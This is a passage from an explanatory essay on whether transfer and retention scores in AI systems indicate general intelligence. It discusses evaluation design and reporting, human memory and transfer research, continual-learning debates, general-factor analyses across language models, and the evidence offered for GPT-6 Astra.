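Untaught copies can show that the provider has updated the model during a long test, but a fixed set of unrelated questions can show it earlier. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a useful check in which the evaluator, before looking for changes, compares two samples of answers from the same model to see how large a difference chance alone can produce.

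The evaluator should also decide beforehand how large a change is harmless, perhaps three points. The model counts as unchanged only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that limit, because a noisy test can easily miss a real change. If the model has changed, the evaluator should analyze results from before and after the update separately. Starting both arms in the same week ensures that any update reaches them at the same stage.

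### What another group needs to repeat the test

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting evaluations, asks how evaluators chose the number of runs and which analyses they planned in advance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, has detailed requirements for human baselines. A report on transfer and retention should include the following:

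1. The system's boundary: model version, harness, tools, memory settings and reasoning effort, with the date of every known change.
2. The full source lesson, the irrelevant lesson and all the work done during the delay, including amounts and feedback.
3. The test items, their distance ratings and the untaught copies' pre-test scores. If the items must stay private, the report should explain how the evaluator made them, give samples, and name whoever audited them.
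4. A dated plan, published before the first run, with the main comparison, the number of runs, the smallest difference they could detect, the rule for stopping and the formula for any total.
5. The task orders and random seeds. Reynolds recommends announcing the types of test in advance, drawing the specific ones at random, and publishing the seeds afterwards, so that developers can't prepare for them and outsiders can check the draw.
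6. The grading rules and code, including the version of any model that acted as a judge.
7. Scores for every item in every run, including failed runs and the reason for excluding any of them.
8. Each transfer and retention score with its confidence interval, the number of independent copies behind it, and any correction for multiple comparisons.
9. For a human baseline, the number of people, how the evaluator recruited them, their qualifications, time limits, tools and dropout rate, and any way in which their test differed from the system's. If there is no baseline, the report should explain why.
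10. The cost, running time and number of tokens for each arm.

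## Testing whether the scores indicate general intelligence

Suppose the accounting assistant retains the payment rule after months of other work, applies it in the warehouse without a hint and beats every control copy, and another laboratory gets the same results. A sceptic could accept these results and still deny that they have anything to do with general intelligence. The dispute would then be about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

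The claim that transfer and retention indicate general intelligence could mean that any system with both is generally intelligent, that no system can be generally intelligent without both, or that systems with more of them tend to be more generally intelligent. A single counterexample can refute either of the first two claims, but testing the third requires scores from many systems.

### Are they sufficient or necessary?

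Retention is not sufficient for general intelligence. A database keeps every invoice entered in it but cannot book a payment. Transfer isn't sufficient either, because very simple systems that nobody would call intelligent show it. For example, the pole-balancing program that trained in high gravity also worked in low gravity.

Transfer and retention together are better evidence of general intelligence than either alone, since a system that applies what it learns to distant domains and remembers it can build on its own work for years. But the conclusion depends on how general intelligence is defined. A newborn baby will learn, transfer and retain a great deal, yet can do almost nothing so far. The baby could count as generally intelligent if the term means efficiency in learning, but not if it means matching an educated adult. Under the second definition, transfer and retention are signs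 of what a system may become.

The best-known evidence that retention isn't necessary comes from the patient H.M. In 1953, when H.M. was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that H.M. could form almost no lasting new memories. When Milner tested him in 1955, he thought it was March 1953 and he was still 27. Yet his IQ was 112, above the average of 100 and slightly higher than before the operation.

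One reply is that H.M. was like a pretrained model, because he had learned language, arithmetic and much else before the operation and kept it. His case shows that a mind can keep reasoning after it stops storing new events, but not that it could have developed without storing anything. An IQ test also takes only one sitting, so his score of 112 would not have predicted that he would need other people to look after him for the rest of his life.

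A later study, published in 1997 by Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues, complicates the reply. It described three young people whose hippocampus had been damaged at birth or in childhood. They forgot the events of the day, but they went to ordinary schools, learned to read and picked up a normal stock of facts. So intelligence can develop without good memory for events. But these children did retain words and facts, so their cases don't show that it can develop with no retention at all.

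A frozen language model doesn't lack long-term retention entirely, because its weights retain what it learned in training. Like the amnesic patient H.M., it doesn't retain what it encounters afterward.

### Is far transfer a fair standard?

People may not show much far transfer themselves. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, then tested them on other sizes and shapes. Much of the improvement did not carry over, even to tasks that looked very similar. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice helps with a new task only to the extent that the two tasks share identical elements.

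Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined the results of many experiments on chess lessons, music lessons and memory training, which advocates expect to improve thinking in general. The average benefit to other abilities was small, and it was close to zero in studies that gave the control group some other engaging activity. If people are the model of general intelligence and their training rarely transfers to distant abilities, it seems unfair to require such transfer from a machine.

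People's test scores still correlate, which shows that a general factor doesn't require this kind of transfer. Krakauer lists several explanations for the correlation. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, and that scores correlate because the samples overlap. According to a more recent theory, abilities help each other grow during childhood. That would be a slow kind of transfer, which could easily fail to appear within a few months of chess lessons.

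Research on analogy provides better evidence for far transfer. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave people a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also harm healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people find it unaided, about 30% find it after reading a story about a general who splits an army among several roads, and about 75% find it once they are told that the story may help.

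Schooling also seems to have broad effects. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points, although the gain may be in particular skills rather than the general factor. In 1988, Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett found that two years of graduate study in psychology or medicine greatly improved students' statistical reasoning about everyday problems. Graduate study in chemistry did not, and the chemistry students are a good control because they also spent two more years at university.

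These findings conflict less than they seem to. Sala and Gobet examined whether practising one skill strengthens abilities that share little with it. The research on analogy examines whether people can apply a particular idea in a new setting, which is also what the warehouse problem tests. That problem is a fair test for a machine if the pass mark is based on how people perform. If only 30 percent of people notice the connection without a hint, an assistant that notices it 40 percent of the time is doing well.

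### When retention gets in the way

A general learner might also do better by forgetting. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei et al., 2026) compares two extreme ways of learning a series of tasks. One learner trains on a mixture of data from every task so far. The other resets its weights whenever the task changes and trains only on the new data. Both get the same number of updates and are scored by their average error on the current task, including errors made while learning it.

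The retaining learner usually starts each task with an advantage. But it has to find weights that suit all its tasks, so it may settle at a slightly higher error than a learner that has to suit only one. Lanzillotta and colleagues call this lasting difference instability. The benefit of retention per example is

(extra early errors from starting over − extra early errors when retaining) ÷ length of the task − instability.

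Old knowledge is most valuable when there is little time to learn afresh. Suppose the company changes its payment rules periodically. After each change, an assistant that starts over makes 60 extra mistakes while learning the new rules, and one that retains everything makes 10. From then on, the old rules cause the retaining assistant to make two more mistakes per 100 payments. The two assistants have made the same number of extra mistakes after (60 − 10) ÷ 0.02 = 2,500 payments. If the rules change every 1,000 payments, retention prevents a net 50 − 20 = 30 mistakes per change. If they change every 5,000, it adds a net 100 − 50 = 50 mistakes.

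The table gives the average accuracy, or success rate for the robot tasks, over each sequence.

| Sequence of tasks | Starting over | Retaining everything |
|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of photograph that changed gradually from 2004 to 2014 | 46.5% | 68.1% |
| Five unrelated collections of images | 47.0% | 43.0% |
| Ten tasks for a robot arm | 51.4% | 27.4% |

Retention improved performance a lot when the tasks changed gradually and hurt performance when they had little in common. Its lead on the gradually changing photographs shrank from about 22 points to 9 with four times as many updates per task, as the formula predicts. The robot figures vary widely and come from one ordering of the tasks, so the size of the loss there is uncertain.

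A learner often does best when it trains on some of its past tasks but not all of them. Lanzillotta and colleagues simulated a learner that trains only on its most recent tasks, in a world that drifts at random. When each task lasted one step, the best number of recent tasks to train on was 173. With 100 steps per task it was two, and with 1,000 it was one. In a world that stays within fixed bounds, training on all past tasks is best.

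Lanzillotta and colleagues stress that they have shown only that full retention is not always optimal. Their mathematical results for different kinds of drift assume a simple form of error, and their neural network experiments support the same pattern but do not prove it. Their score also counts memory of an old task only if it helps with the current one, but a company that still has customers on last year's terms needs both sets of rules. An assistant with external memory can keep the old rules in a dated note, which does no harm unless the assistant retrieves it at the wrong time.

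The result is still a good reason not to treat perfect retention as the ideal. Before the test, the evaluator should list the lessons that will still be valid when it ends, and score retention only on those. Otherwise, a system that never discards anything will score higher than one that keeps only what it needs.

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik raises the broader objection that general intelligence, "artificial or natural," does not exist, because different problems need different abilities and some of these conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. If fast learning and stability conflict in the same way in machines, averaging scores for the two may not measure any single ability.

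Even if each system has to trade learning speed against retention, there can still be a general factor across systems. A household that spends more on its home has less left for a car, yet rich households tend to spend more on both. In AI, training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model) is comparable to income, and models with more of it may both learn faster and retain more.

### Is continual learning the main missing ability?

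The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) notes that researchers often name continual learning as a major missing component of current models. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls the term redundant because "all learning is continual," and puts large language models at about a quarter of intelligence. The argument rests on what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever a system has learned is an approximation that it must keep updating. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable." He and Javed have a commercial interest in this view because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually.

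The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view from trying to use the models for work. According to Transformer, he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and did not expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added that AI companies pay for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this would make little sense if the companies were close to a system that could pick up such skills on the job, as a person does. But a company close to such a system might still pay for these environments as a hedge, or because skills trained in advance are useful to customers straight away.

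Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) argues that models that keep learning after release will upset current assumptions about safety rules, competition and how tightly customers are tied to one supplier.

Others at the leading companies agreed that models lacked continual learning but expected it to come easily. Transformer reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it might prove easier than it seems, and that Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The newest models improve over ten playthroughs of a board game by keeping notes, but that is far from learning a job over a year, so whether Douglas's prediction has come true depends on what counts as satisfying.

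The opposing view is that broad training and long contexts will be enough. Patel complained that a model learns a writer's preferences during a session but loses them when the session ends. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the writer could collect good examples and put them in the context at the start of every session. The newsletter Interconnects calls Patel's complaint "a systems problem rather than a learning problem," which better management of context and memory should solve.

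Recent results on unfamiliar games strengthen this side of the argument. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to February, found that the best scores fell from over 96 percent on the first version of the ARC puzzles to 84.6 percent on the second and 13 percent on an early version of the third, which requires learning by interaction. The survey listed interactive learning as unsolved. Seven months later, GPT-6 Astra scored close to 100 percent on the third version with the help of an adapter that preserved its reasoning, and any learning about each game took place in its context.

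Much of the dispute is about where a system should store what it learns. Some people want to change the model's weights and others want to give it better notes, but both groups think retention is necessary, since a collection of saved examples is also a form of retention. Interconnects agrees that language models without memory features are "hopeless" at continual learning. Only someone who believes that training can cover everything in advance would deny that a system needs retention.

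An experiment could narrow the rest of the disagreement. A writer edits 50 paragraphs with one copy of a model, and researchers then train that copy's weights on the corrections. They keep a second copy's weights fixed and put the 20 most useful corrections in its context. Both copies write new paragraphs, which the writer rates without knowing which copy wrote them. If the second copy does equally well, and still does after 5,000 corrections, when only a small selection fits in its context, Mowshowitz is right about this kind of work. If it falls behind as the number of corrections grows, the result would support Patel's view.

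### Do the scores go together across models?

If the claim about tendencies is right, models with high transfer scores will also tend to have high retention scores, and both scores will correlate with other abilities. Doleh and Chinnam, for instance, expect a correlation above 0.5 between their two closest measures.

Researchers have already done this kind of analysis with ordinary benchmarks. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge were all positively correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation in scores. Newer studies had similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation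 of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that accounted for 75 percent of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one that accounted for almost 70 percent, but also found up to two smaller factors that were larger than chance would produce.

A strong factor may only mean that the tests are alike. Ilić and Gignac's three measures of specialist knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were nearly the same test. None of the 12 tests covered memory. Ilić and Gignac also left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning how much a model has already learned. A transfer experiment could help to settle that question.

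The number of weights in a model correlated at 0.54 with its general score, so size accounts for about 29 percent (0.54²) of the variation in that score. Training compute could account for more, because it also depends on the amount of training data, which the number of weights doesn't capture. Krakauer controlled for release date instead, which accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variation in individual benchmarks. One factor explained 90 percent of the variation before this control and 77 percent of the remaining variation after it. The tendency of newer models to score higher therefore doesn't fully account for the factor, but the factor could still reflect differences in compute between models released at about the same time.

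Krakauer also removed the general factor itself and looked for trade-offs in what remained. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, with a mean of −0.24. The arithmetic alone produces this result, so it isn't evidence for Gopnik's view. The five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the factor, so removing it leaves five remainders that add up to about zero for every model. If one is above zero, the others must on average be below it, and the mean correlation has to be about −1/4. Only the pattern among the pairs can be informative, such as the positive correlation that remained between the two hardest tests of mathematics and science.

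To test transfer and retention in this way, an evaluator would measure both in many models and calculate their correlation with compute held constant. If *r* is the correlation between the two scores, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with the logarithm of training compute, the partial correlation is

(*r* − *ab*) ÷ √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

If transfer and retention correlate at 0.6 with each other and each correlates at 0.7 with compute, their partial correlation controlling for compute is (0.6 − 0.49) ÷ 0.51, or about 0.22, so compute accounts for most of the original correlation. If they correlated at 0.4 instead, the partial correlation would be about −0.18, which would suggest a trade-off between transfer and retention at a given level of compute. Companies seldom publish training compute, so evaluators will often have to use estimates.

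| Partial correlations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Transfer, retention and other abilities all positive | One general factor that includes learning |
| Transfer and retention positive with each other only | A separate learning ability that benchmarks miss |
| All close to zero | Separate skills, or scores that are too noisy |
| Transfer and retention negative | A trade-off between them |

*AI Cartography* (2026) makes this comparison more formally by fitting rival statistical models to the same scores. In one, each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability. In another, a single ability *g* explains everything the scores have in common, so an AI system's score on an item is the item's loading multiplied by the system's *g*, plus error. For transfer and retention, an evaluator should add a statistical model with both a general factor and a separate learning factor.

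Noise can seriously weaken the measured correlation between transfer and retention. A transfer score is the difference between the scores of a taught copy of a model and an untaught one, and this difference is less reliable than the scores themselves. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between systems. If the taught and untaught scores each have a reliability of 0.9 and correlate at 0.8 across models, the reliability of the difference is (0.9 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. If retention scores also have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 between transfer and retention will show up as about 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The median reliability of Ilić and Gignac's tests was 0.97, which partly explains why their correlations were so high.

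The small number of models is also a problem. An 80 percent chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.22 requires roughly 170 independent models, but the gain scores from Continual Learning Bench cover 12 systems built on five models. A benchmark could reach 170 by including many small open models, but variants of the same model are not independent, and results from small models may not hold for the best ones.

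The evaluator should also measure general ability on copies that play no part in the transfer test. Otherwise, an untaught copy that happens to score badly will make the model look both less able and better at transfer, and such chance results will create a negative correlation between the two measures.

Even a clear positive correlation would not show that a single capacity causes both scores. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical factor, which summarises test results, from a mental capacity that produces them. A useful test is whether the scores predict anything that a breadth score misses. An evaluator could measure breadth, transfer and retention in a set of models, then give every model three months of an unfamiliar job whose tasks resemble none of the tests. Suppose breadth alone predicts 60 percent of the variation in the results. If all three scores together predict 75 percent, transfer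 and retention add something, but if the figure rises only to 61 percent, they are hardly worth measuring. The evaluator should check the predictions on models that were not used to fit them, because adding scores always improves the fit to the original data.

### The evidence for GPT-6 Astra

The AGI Society's 10 September 2026 review of the claims that GPT-6 Astra is AGI shows what evidence was available to judge them. The table sorts the results in the review's summary by the kind of claim they could support.

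| Kind of evidence | Results for Astra in the summary | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, 41.4% on AutomationBench | How much came from training on similar problems |
| Learning within a task | ARC-AGI-3, under two harnesses | Whether one game helps with the next |
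| Retention in a later session | None | Whether Astra keeps a lesson through other work |
| Transfer compared with an untaught copy | None | Whether a lesson in one domain helps in another |

The review acknowledges that some of the abilities researchers have proposed as signs of general intelligence "have not been directly evaluated" on Astra. This gap in the evidence doesn't suggest that Astra would fail. A defender of the claim could also point out that ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person, and that Astra used 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the human baseline. This result is strong evidence of efficient learning in one kind of game.

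The review also compares Astra with older proposals, some of which would test retention implicitly. In the Robot Student Test, a machine must attend university and earn a degree, which it could hardly do if it forgot each term's work before the next. The Nilsson Employment Test requires a machine to do the jobs that people do. By contrast, the test by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage sets ten very different tasks and treats success on eight as strong evidence of generality, so a system could pass on breadth alone, without showing retention. For two of the oldest proposals, including Turing's Imitation Game, the review lists only "prior GPT evidence," which makes success by Astra likely but doesn't show it directly.

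Epoch AI's board-game tests added some evidence about learning within weeks, but they left open whether Astra had discovered its winning trick through practice.

ARC Prize's games could provide a first test of transfer with little extra effort. When Astra could run code, it wrote programs for each game. In one maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added others for combat and predicting patrols. An evaluator could start three copies of Astra on a different maze game, the first with these files, the second with files from a game without a maze, and the third with no files. If the first copy needs fewer actions than the other two, something it learned in the old maze helped in the new one. Running the comparison a week later, after each copy has worked on 50 unrelated games with its files still in place, would also test retention.
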